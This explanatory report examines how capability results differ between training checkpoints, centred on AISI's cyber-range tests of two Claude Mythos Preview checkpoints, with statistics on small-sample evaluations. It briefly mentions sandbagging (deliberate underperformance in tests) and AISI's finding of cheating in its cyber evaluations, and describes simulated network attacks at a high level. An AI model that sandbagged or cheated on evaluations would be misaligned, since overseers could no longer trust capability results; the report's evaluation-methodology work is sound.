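# How AI Capabilities Change Between Training Checkpoints, and What One Pre-Deployment Evaluation Can Certify

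## Checkpoints, capability tests and what a release decision rests on

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which reports how Anthropic's model performed in simulated cyberattacks. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had done better.

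A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds) at one point in training. Developers save many checkpoints of a large model, and these can differ in ability. In a pre-deployment evaluation, the developer or an outside body tests the capabilities and safety of one or a few checkpoints before the model's release. The developer then decides, partly from the results, who may use the model and with what protections. The less the tested checkpoint resembles the released one, the less the results support that decision.

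### How training produces checkpoints

Developers train a large model in stages, each starting from the checkpoint that the previous stage produced. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes these stages. In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature, and acquires most of its knowledge. In the middle phase that follows, the developers train the model to handle more text at once and already include examples of the multi-step work that AI agents do.

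Post-training follows this learning from text. Developers give the model example answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), train it to favour the better of two answers (preference tuning), and have it attempt tasks, strengthening whatever behaviour earned a reward (reinforcement learning). Post-training also includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests and to behave as its developer wants. In Mythos Preview's system card, the safety document that accompanies the model, Anthropic describes the post-training as "substantial" and says the aim was an assistant that acts on a published set of values.

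The order of training stages varies, and safety training does not always come last. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that runs from instruction following through alignment (work on the model's conduct) to reasoning, so a stage that adds ability comes after one that shapes behaviour.

Some checkpoints combine several earlier ones. For all but their smallest model, the K2-Horizon developers average the last pre-training checkpoints into one before continuing, and the Instella-MoE developers merge models they trained on different data mixtures. Training stages can also be short. Post-training of the largest K2-Horizon model took 13.3 days, including 4.7 days of reinforcement learning, so two checkpoints with quite different training may be less than two weeks apart.

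### Where the tests fall

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, described its members' practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Some developers run quick automated tests throughout training to catch a jump in ability early. Developers mostly run thorough tests near the end of training, partly because a standard test may reveal little about a model that has not been fine-tuned. Thorough testing of a model that may be close to a dangerous level of ability takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if something unexpected turns up.

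Some risks begin before release. A model that can act on its own might do damage inside its developer's systems, and a thief might copy the weights. A developer may therefore want evidence before its own staff start using the model. The table compares the usual sequence with what Anthropic and AISI have published about Mythos Preview.

| Point in the model's life | What usually happens | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 |
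|---|---|---|
| Training under way | The developer runs quick tests on successive checkpoints | Early signs of very strong general abilities |
| Before internal use | The developer may review the model's behaviour | A 24-hour alignment review, Anthropic's first of this kind |
| Internal use | Staff work with an early version | From 24 February |
| Before release | The developer runs its full tests; outside bodies receive a checkpoint | Tests by Anthropic, AISI and other external groups |
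| Release | Users or partners receive one version of the weights | 7 April, to a small number of partners, for cyber defence |
| After release | Outside bodies may test again | AISI receives a newer checkpoint and reports on it in May |

Staff first used the model in February, six weeks before its release, and the version they received was an early one. For its own assessment, Anthropic generally evaluates several checkpoints and bases its final judgement on the release candidates and the trend during training.

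### What one name can cover

"Claude Mythos Preview" can mean the tested checkpoint, the released model or the deployed system. The tested checkpoint is whichever version of the weights the evaluators had. The released model is the version that users or partners receive. The deployed system is the released model plus everything around it, including the filters that block dangerous requests, the tools the model can call and the limits on who may log in.

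Some developers give intermediate checkpoints different names from the finished model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published post-training recipe, reserves the name "Rufus-Air" for the final checkpoint of an eight-stage pipeline and labels each intermediate checkpoint with its stage, such as "Rufus-Air SFT". The pipeline starts from another developer's public base weights, which that developer also used to make a different finished model, GLM-4.5-Air.

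Outsiders had to label the versions of Mythos Preview. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, distinguishes an "early" version, taken from an internal checkpoint, from the "April" version that partners received on 7 April. It attributes part of the public dispute over the model to benchmark results from the early version. Epoch AI also treats the newer checkpoint in AISI's May post as the April version. If that is right, AISI's first published results came from a different version than the one partners received.

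### Why testers remove the safeguards

Evaluators often ask for a version of the model that will not refuse requests. Anthropic trains a "helpful only" version of its models, without safeguards, and uses it for some of its tests of catastrophic risk. Members of the Frontier Model Forum keep similar "low-refusal models" only for assessment. Testers may also switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor requests and answers and block the dangerous ones.

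A model can score low on a capability test because it refuses or because it lacks the ability. An attacker may get past a refusal with a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safety training) or cheap fine-tuning, and the risk then depends on the underlying ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, write that access to versions of the model that don't refuse may give evaluators a head start over attackers. Evaluators need that head start for their failure to find a danger to be reassuring, and they lose it if someone steals the weights.

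Switching off a classifier doesn't change a model's weights, but a low-refusal model has different weights from the released model and sometimes has extra fine-tuning towards the dangerous skill. In either case, the score does not describe the deployed system. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI warns that its test results for two OpenAI models do not reflect performance in public deployment because it had disabled their cyber safeguards. The Mythos Preview system card reports results for the final checkpoint with safeguards on, unless it notes otherwise. Two published scores for the same model can differ solely because one test had safeguards on and the other had them off.

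### Capability, propensity and thresholds

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when someone directs it to. A propensity evaluation measures how it tends to behave, for instance by placing it in a situation where it could do harm and appears to be unobserved. When AISI tested Mythos Preview, it explicitly told the model to attack and gave it network access, so the test measured capability and didn't show whether the model would ever attack unprompted. If a model tends to underperform deliberately in tests, which researchers call sandbagging, its capability results would be unreliable.

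Release policies depend mostly on capability. Several large developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have published frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers known chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

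No test score corresponds directly to a sentence like that, so developers rely on indirect arguments. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they may show that a new model scores below an older one that they already consider safe. They may test whether the model supplies a skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as laboratory technique. Or they may simulate a large part of the attack from end to end. The comparison with an older model takes the least work, and it works well while the new model is so far from the threshold that even a large measurement error would not matter. Close to the threshold, a small gain in score could mean a meaningful increase in danger, so a difference between two checkpoints that would go unnoticed in a weak model can decide the outcome. Developers therefore leave a safety margin between the measured score and the threshold.

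### How hard the testers try

Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. It involves prompting and can also include further training. Much of the effort goes into the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. The token budget, the amount of text the model may read and write in one attempt, also matters because a model that runs out halfway through an attack fails however capable it is.

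The right amount of effort in a capability test depends on its purpose. To track progress over the years, AISI gives every model the same simple scaffold and 2.5 million tokens per task. It acknowledges that this understates what the models can do, but keeps the set-up fixed so that old and new models remain comparable. For its longer simulations, it allows up to 100 million tokens. A threshold decision calls for more effort. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to match what the relevant attackers could realistically achieve with their resources, and to leave room for better techniques, since prompts and tools often improve quickly after a release.

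### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained security exercise. The model receives a target system with a weakness and solves the task by exploiting that weakness to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. AISI sorts its tasks into four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". Even the hardest tasks test particular skills in isolation, whereas a real intrusion chains together dozens of steps across many machines.

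Cyber ranges fill that gap with simulated networks in which the model must carry out a multi-step attack. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) lists the steps as exploring the network, scanning for weaknesses, exploiting them, gaining higher privileges and moving from one machine to the next. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Evaluators can report the share of attempts that succeed completely (the pass rate) or the average number of steps completed, which also reflects partial progress.

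The main example below is offensive cyber ability because success is easy to check. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI reported on in December 2026, where a model succeeds only if it recovers the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of one administrator account. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges, includes software that records each attack and verifies success from the evidence. Testers can also make the tasks as long as they like, time human experts on them, and run two checkpoints on the same range many times. Biological ability is harder to test because legal and safety limits force evaluators to use stand-ins for the dangerous task, and trials with human novices are slow and expensive.

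Both ranges have a clear goal but are unrealistic in other ways. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy's machines run automated protection, but no person or AI system responds to an intrusion. A fault in its router also gave the models an easier starting position than AISI had intended.

### Reporting a score and certifying a risk level

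A fully stated score includes how often a particular checkpoint succeeded at a set of tasks, the scaffold and token budget it was given, and which safeguards were removed. Certifying a risk level would mean claiming that, once people have the deployed system, the chance of a specified harm will stay below a specified level for a specified time. The harms in question are large. For regulatory purposes, Anthropic counts more than 50 deaths from a single incident, or a billion dollars of damage, as examples of catastrophe.

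A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, has to connect the two claims. It needs estimates of how many people might attempt the harm, how likely they are to try, and how often they would succeed outside the laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum describes ways to combine such figures with test results and reports no consensus on the method. A safety case also needs grounds for treating a failed attempt as a sign of inability. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a success proves the model can do at least that much, while a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right approach.

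In practice, developers make release decisions without being able to certify that a model is safe. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons to be "very low but not negligible" with its protections in place, and said that its overall conclusion involved judgement calls. It restricted Mythos Preview to partners because of the model's cyber abilities, although its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework that contains its thresholds, did not require this.

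The safety case also depends on the tested checkpoint being close enough to the released model. Some developers test a nearby checkpoint and then use automated measurements to confirm that later changes stay within bounds. The Frontier Model Forum judged in 2025 that these techniques were not yet reliable, and said that developers therefore make cautious assumptions about how much a model's abilities may still change.

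## Government tests of two checkpoints of the same model

AISI published results for one checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and for a newer checkpoint in May. Both checkpoints had to attack the same two simulated networks, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The newer checkpoint completed the attack on one network twice as often as the older checkpoint. It also completed the attack on the other network, which no model had done before. AISI has not said how much or what kind of training separated the two checkpoints.

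### The two ranges

"The Last Ones" is a simulated corporate network. The attacker's objective is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Besides the usual steps of an intrusion, the model must steal login credentials and reverse-engineer software (work out how a program functions without seeing its source code). The attack's 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones so that testers can score partial progress.

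In AISI's original experiments on this range, the model used Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with standard hacking tools, plus some additional specialist tools. A simple agent program let it reason, issue a command, read the result and repeat. A long attack produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the program condensed earlier text along the way.

AISI's paper on both ranges, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, describes "Cooling Tower", the industrial range, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Such systems are part of operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment, but the attacker also has to get through sections of ordinary IT. The range has fewer steps than the other one, but that does not make it easier. None of the seven models covered in the paper, released between August 2024 and February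 2026, completed either attack.

### The April results

AISI gave the first checkpoint ten attempts at "The Last Ones", which no model had previously completed. It completed three of the attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps over ten attempts with the same token budget.

Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps each. Opus 4.6 failed every time and averaged 16. Most of Mythos Preview's lead therefore came from the three attempts it completed. Two checkpoints could differ in the same way, with typical attempts getting about equally far but one checkpoint more likely to get past the obstacles that stop most attempts.

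The checkpoint did not complete "Cooling Tower". AISI cautioned that this was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the IT sections. The checkpoint was still making progress on the ranges when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so a higher limit would probably have improved its results.

The checkpoint succeeded 73% of the time on "expert" capture-the-flag tasks, which AISI says typically require deep knowledge of cybersecurity. No model had completed a task at this level before April 2025. The lowest level suits a novice with some technical background, such as a data analyst. Mythos Preview had five attempts at each task, with up to 50 million tokens for the two harder levels and 2.5 million for the two easier ones.

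AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had given it access. This was only a lower bound on the model's ability, a limitation that became important within weeks.

### The May results

After publishing those results, AISI received a newer checkpoint and ran the ranges again. The newer checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. The table compares these results with those of the two nearest competitors.

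| Model | "The Last Ones": attempts completed | "The Last Ones": average steps | "Cooling Tower": attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Shown only in a chart | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | Shown only in a chart | 3 of 10 |

AISI concluded that "notable capability jumps do not always require new model releases." It had changed its estimate of what the most advanced models could do even though Anthropic had announced nothing new.

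The two ranges support that lesson to different degrees. Both checkpoints could finish the attack on "The Last Ones", and the newer one did so more often, but with ten attempts each, chance may explain part of the difference. Only the newer checkpoint solved "Cooling Tower". The first had stalled in the IT sections, so the newer one must have got through them and then completed the industrial part. A tester who saw only the April result would have had reason to think this attack was still beyond the model's ability.

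There are no comparable before-and-after figures for the shorter tasks. In May, AISI used them to estimate time horizons, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take a human expert more than eight hours, on every attempt, with only 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and solved the sixth after AISI lifted the token limit. The longest task in the collection takes 12 hours, so AISI could not put a firm upper bound on either model's time horizon. It did not say which checkpoint produced these figures, and it gave no new score for the expert level. Even a full repeat might have shown little, because a test cannot measure much improvement in a model that already succeeds nearly every time.

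According to the same post, AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of 8 months the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both performed well above either trend, and AISI did not know whether this reflected a faster trend or an isolated break from the existing one.

AISI does not say in either post whether the agent software stayed the same between the two rounds, or whether either checkpoint had its safeguards removed. If the newer checkpoint refused fewer requests or had better tools, its score would have risen without any gain in underlying ability. AISI, which ran both tests, attributes the stronger results to the newer checkpoint, which is the most natural reading. Any count of completed attacks also needs care, because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of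 its cyber capability evaluations.

### Which version each tester had

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected partner organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their software. Epoch AI takes AISI's newer checkpoint to be the "April" version that these partners received.

The timing of AISI's work fits this account, but it would fit equally well if Anthropic had trained the model further after 7 April and sent AISI the result. AISI described its first round as pre-deployment testing and said that it received the newer checkpoint after publishing the results. It described that checkpoint only as "newer" and did not say that it was the version the partners had.

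If Epoch AI is right, the pre-deployment results understated what partners could already do with the model on the day AISI published them. If AISI's second checkpoint was newer still, the partners' version may have been either of AISI's two checkpoints or one between them. Anthropic's system card mainly reports its own tests on the final checkpoint, so the company's release decision did not depend on AISI's figures alone.

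Anthropic has also not disclosed how far it had trained the earlier checkpoint. In the system card, Anthropic says it gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, but does not say which checkpoint each group received. AISI does not date the checkpoints or describe the training stages they had been through. The newer one may have had more practice at security tasks, more general training in long multi-step work, or something else. Without that information, outsiders cannot work out how quickly the ability grew, or whether a similar amount of further training would produce a similar jump in another model.

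METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, also tested an early version in March 2026. It estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning it expected the model to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled human that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has listed the model as "Claude Mythos Preview (early)" since 8 May.

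It is unknown whether METR and AISI tested the same early checkpoint. METR's label matches the one Epoch AI uses, but neither METR nor AISI has published anything that would identify the weights. Anthropic's staff had been using what the company calls the "first early version" since 24 February. The word "first" suggests that others followed, so the label "early" may refer to several checkpoints.

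As of September 2026, METR's log showed no test of a later Mythos Preview checkpoint. An improvement would have been hard to measure, because METR warned when it added the early version that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Testing a model also usually takes METR at least one to two weeks and about 1,000 runs, with six runs per task. METR says it skips some releases for lack of capacity, and retesting a model would leave less of it for models it has never measured.

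Other evaluators have mostly compared models with different names. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that builds and runs cyber tests for AI developers, compares that model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI lists several joint tests with its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These include an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026 and, under CAISI's earlier name, pre-deployment tests of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. AISI presents none of them as a comparison of checkpoints from one training process. It has also tested what it calls a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5, but that work concerned the model's behavior, and the listing mentions only one snapshot.

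### How the shared name misled comparisons

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, some observers pointed out that it did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and had caused no catastrophe. They concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated. That impression could easily arise because two checkpoints shared the name "Mythos Preview". In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, the same as the first checkpoint, but the newer checkpoint completed it in six of ten. GPT-5.5 had also not completed "Cooling Tower".

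Epoch AI tried to settle the dispute in June 2026 by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, which places models on a common scale even when they were not all run on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months), and the early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5.

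On this scale, two checkpoints of one model were roughly four months of ordinary progress apart. The estimate is imprecise because the intervals are wide, and the April version's interval overlaps that of GPT-5.5. It still shows roughly how far off a reader could be in applying the early version's score to the model that partners were using.

The index mostly measures exploit development, the skill of turning a known weakness into a working attack. Much of the April version's lead comes from AISI's ranges and three benchmarks, ExploitGym, ExploitBench and SCONE-Bench. ExploitGym contains 898 real weaknesses in widely used software, and the model has to use each one to run code of its choosing on the target. ExploitBench covers 41 weaknesses in Chrome's JavaScript engine and gives credit for partial success. SCONE-Bench, which Anthropic built, consists of 405 Ethereum blockchain programs that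 thieves had exploited.

Epoch AI had to use whatever results others had published, so its comparison of the two versions is looser than AISI's. In its notes, Epoch AI attributes a score on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark of defensive work, to the early version and a score on ExploitBench to the April version. The two versions' positions on the index therefore appear to rest partly on different tests. Epoch AI also could not include the strongest sign of a change between checkpoints, the "Cooling Tower" completions, because AISI had not published the average number of steps.

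Saturation added to the confusion. Scores on many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were so close to the maximum that even the April version could not score much higher. Epoch AI found the larger gap only after newer and harder benchmarks appeared. Even a reader who checked which version each score belonged to could have concluded from the older tests that the models were about equal.

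Labels also disappear when one publication reuses another's results. AISI calculated from METR's data that the length of software tasks models can complete doubles every 4.2 months, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. METR's only entry for the model is marked "early", but AISI's note just says "Mythos Preview". The same AISI post also reports on the newer checkpoint.

Evidence from actual use comes mainly from organisations with partner access and is harder to interpret. Epoch AI counted the serious software weaknesses that 21 organisations had recorded, and the total was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Spending may explain part of this increase, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. In the code library curl, which other AI tools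 had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. No matching figures exist for the early version, so it is unclear how much the difference between the checkpoints matters in practice.

### Zero Energy: two versions with two names

AISI's December 2026 report on the Zero Energy range covers two versions of an OpenAI model with different names, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security describes three separate groups of Windows systems, for office work, administration and research. Their protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators and signed or encrypted internal traffic.

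Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberate route to the target, so the models had to find their own. AISI spent five months building the range and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut its twelfth run short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt.

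The two Astra versions had the same pass rate, but the later one was much faster and cheaper. Help Net Security gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per successful run for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, a drop of about 64% in time and 61% in cost. An attacker with a fixed budget could make roughly two and a half times as many attempts with the later version, and defenders would have far less time to notice each one. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

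Part of the saving may be unrelated to ability, because cost also depends on what OpenAI charges per token, and running time depends on how fast its computers deliver the answers. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens. Comparing this with the same figure for GPT-6 Astra would show how much of the saving came from needing less work to find a route.

GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra always did, but Irregular measured a smaller gap on a different set of simulated attacks, where their average success rates were 27% and 59%. On the hard challenges in Irregular's collection based on real software and hardware, the rates were 17% and 39%, and neither model solved any in the most difficult group. When a range has one final goal, a substantial but partial improvement can appear as a jump from never succeeding to always succeeding. The same may be true, on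 a smaller scale, of the change from no completions to three on "Cooling Tower".

The fault in Zero Energy's router let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the company, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer machines. They still had no login details. In the words Mathur quotes, they began from "a position of assumed compromise". AISI had also switched off one of Windows's built-in protections for stored credentials because it did not work well in the simulation. These problems weaken any claim about how well the models would do against a real company, but they affect the comparison between the two Astra versions less, because both faced the same faulty range.

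AISI published its report after the later version was released to the public. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, which draws on reporting by The Guardian, cites OpenAI as saying that it had released the public version two weeks earlier. OpenAI said this version has tighter restrictions than the one AISI tested, and that anyone who wants to use its cyber functions goes through a separate check.

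## How to tell a real change from noise

A model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next because it picks each token partly at random, and in a long attack one early choice can lead to a different sequence of commands. Ten attempts therefore give only a rough estimate of a checkpoint's long-run success rate. One checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts and the other in six of ten, but chance could fairly often produce a gap that large between two equally capable checkpoints.

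### Testing the Mythos Preview counts

Together, the checkpoints completed nine of their 20 attempts. If the choice of checkpoint made no difference, those nine successes would fall at random among the 20 attempts. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that a random split would be at least as uneven as three and six, in either direction. This probability, the two-sided p-value, is about 0.37. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the two checkpoints are equally able, which would also depend on what one knew about them beforehand.

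A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a count reasonably well. The Wilson interval works better in small samples than the usual formula. At the 95% level, it runs from about 11% to 60% for three successes in ten, and from about 31% to 83% for six in ten. Newcombe's method combines these two intervals into one for the improvement. The counts are compatible with anything from a decline of about 12 percentage points to a gain of about 60.

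The same calculation for "Cooling Tower" requires an assumption, because AISI reported in April that the first checkpoint could not complete the attack but did not give the number of attempts. If it had ten attempts, as on "The Last Ones", Fisher's test comparing no successes with three gives a p-value of about 0.21. If it had five, as some older models did at the full token limit on "The Last Ones", the p-value is about 0.51. The p-value drops below 0.05 only if the first checkpoint failed at least 16 times.

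Ten attempts per checkpoint can reliably detect only very large changes. With the older checkpoint at three completions in ten, the newer one would have needed nine for the difference to be significant. Even if the true success rates were 30% and 60%, an experiment this size would produce a significant result only about 12% of the time. The high p-values are therefore very weak evidence that nothing changed.

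### How many attempts a clear answer needs

The chance that an experiment detects a real difference of a given size is called its power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For two success rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, a standard approximation for the number of attempts per checkpoint is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For rates of 30% and 60%, the formula gives about 42 attempts per checkpoint, or 84 in total. Fisher's test is more conservative and would need nearly 50 per checkpoint. Smaller changes take many more attempts to detect. For rates of 30% and 45%, the formula gives about 163 per checkpoint.

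*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* lists a cost limit of about $80 for "The Last Ones". If that limit applies to each attempt, 84 attempts would cost up to about $6,700 and, at 100 million tokens each, use up to 8.4 billion tokens. Harder ranges, such as Zero Energy, cost more. Successful GPT-6 Astra runs there had a median cost of $429 and a median time of 42.6 hours. At those medians, 84 runs would cost about $36,000 and take about 3,600 hours in total, although evaluators could run many of them in parallel. A large developer can afford this but may not have time for it if it has only a week or two to test before a release.

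Shorter tasks are cheaper per attempt, but a test needs many attempts. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the average run with a 50-million-token limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,500 per checkpoint. AISI said its samples in that study were large enough to show the effect of bigger token budgets but too small to estimate true success rates precisely.

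Repeated failure is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. This figure is called the one-sided 95% upper bound, and for n attempts that all fail, it is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible (95% upper bound) |
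|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

An attacker may not need a high success rate. With a 5% chance per attempt, 20 independent attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success. To rule out a 5% success rate with 95% confidence, a tester needs 59 consecutive failures, assuming the attempts are independent and resemble what an attacker would do.

### Why a real improvement is still likely

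Results on both ranges moved in the same direction, and an exact test can combine them without treating the ranges as equally difficult. It calculates how often chance would give the newer checkpoint nine or more of the 12 completions when the totals on each range stay fixed. The number of attempts the first checkpoint had at "Cooling Tower" is unpublished, but if it was ten, the two-sided p-value is about 0.07, which is much stronger evidence than either range provides alone.

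The two checkpoints also progressed differently during their attempts. In April, the first checkpoint was still gaining steps when it reached the 100-million-token limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that the newer checkpoint's average progress levelled off within the limit, at a high but not maximal number of steps. The paper counts a curve as level when the gain near the limit is less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Counts of completed attacks don't show this kind of change. But the paper used only five attempts per task, so the shape of the curve is uncertain too.

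Background knowledge also favours a real change. Developers train models further to improve them, so a later checkpoint is more likely to be better than worse at long technical work. Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks put the version it calls "April" ahead of the early one, although the index includes AISI's ranges, so it is not independent evidence.

This makes improvement more likely than not, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The gains that attract attention in small experiments tend to be overestimates, because people are more likely to notice and publish a lucky run of successes than an unlucky one. The true success rate may therefore not have doubled.

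### Where the variation comes from

Randomness in a model's answers can be enough to change a ranking. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing test results, warns that one model's scores from two runs of a test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Setting the model to always choose its most likely token would reduce this variation, but people do not necessarily use it that way. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against changing the randomness setting just to get steadier scores, and recommends collecting several answers to each question instead.

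The choice of tasks adds a different kind of uncertainty. A suite with many reverse-engineering tasks will favour a checkpoint trained more on that skill, and repeating the tasks will not correct this. Repeated attempts at one task also tend to succeed or fail together, so 100 attempts spread across 20 tasks provide less information than one attempt at each of 100 tasks. Calculations that ignore this grouping make the result look too precise. According to *evalci*, standard errors (the usual measure of a score's uncertainty) can be more than three times larger when the calculation accounts for the grouping. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical test software are 40 to 60% too small.

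Attempts can differ for reasons unrelated to the model. One of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy was interrupted, so its pass rate is 11 of 11 if that run is excluded and 11 of 12 if it counts as a failure. Such choices affect the pass rate much more when there are ten runs than when there are hundreds.

The scaffold can shift every attempt in the same direction, so more repeats won't average its effect away. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compared two versions of a set-up that let the model keep submitting answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Repeated submission raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points when the software told the model whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when it didn't. If testers added this feedback between two checkpoint tests, they might mistake its effect for an effect of training.

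A low token budget can also hide a difference between checkpoints. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, both Mythos Preview checkpoints would probably have had a pass rate of zero.

Graders also make errors. Software can reliably check a hidden string, but open-ended answers often need a person or another AI model to judge them. Scoring rules also affect results. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* normally gives credit if any submission in an attempt is correct. In its tests without feedback, counting only the first or only the last submission lowered success rates on most benchmarks, especially on a medical one where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

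### Scores that changed while the model's name did not

GPT-5.5's result on "The Last Ones" has two published values. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* both report AISI's original figure of two completions in ten attempts. AISI's post on the pace of cyber progress gives three in ten and doesn't explain the change. AISI may have run ten new attempts, replaced a faulty one, or changed how it scored one.

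The difference is statistically negligible. If the figures come from separate sets of ten attempts, the combined result is five successes in 20, with a Wilson interval from about 11% to 47%. If AISI rescored the same ten attempts, combining the results would count each attempt twice. Readers can't tell which happened. Either way, one extra success moved the pass rate by ten percentage points, a third of the gap between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints.

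Mythos Preview's reported scores on the expert capture-the-flag tasks show a similar discrepancy. AISI's April post gives a 73% success rate, but The Decoder's account of the GPT-5.5 evaluation gives 68.6%, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.5. Neither source explains the drop. It probably doesn't reflect a change in the model, because the later evaluation still listed Mythos Preview as completing "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, so its figures probably come from the first checkpoint.

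The Decoder lists four expert-level scores, 71.4%, 68.6%, 52.4% and 48.6%, which are all consistent with a test of 21 tasks with five attempts each, or 105 attempts in total. If the April test was the same size, 73% would mean 77 successes and 68.6% would mean 72. Repeating the same test could easily produce a difference of five successes. The tasks may also have changed, since AISI's publications describe collections of 71, 78 and 95 capture-the-flag tasks.

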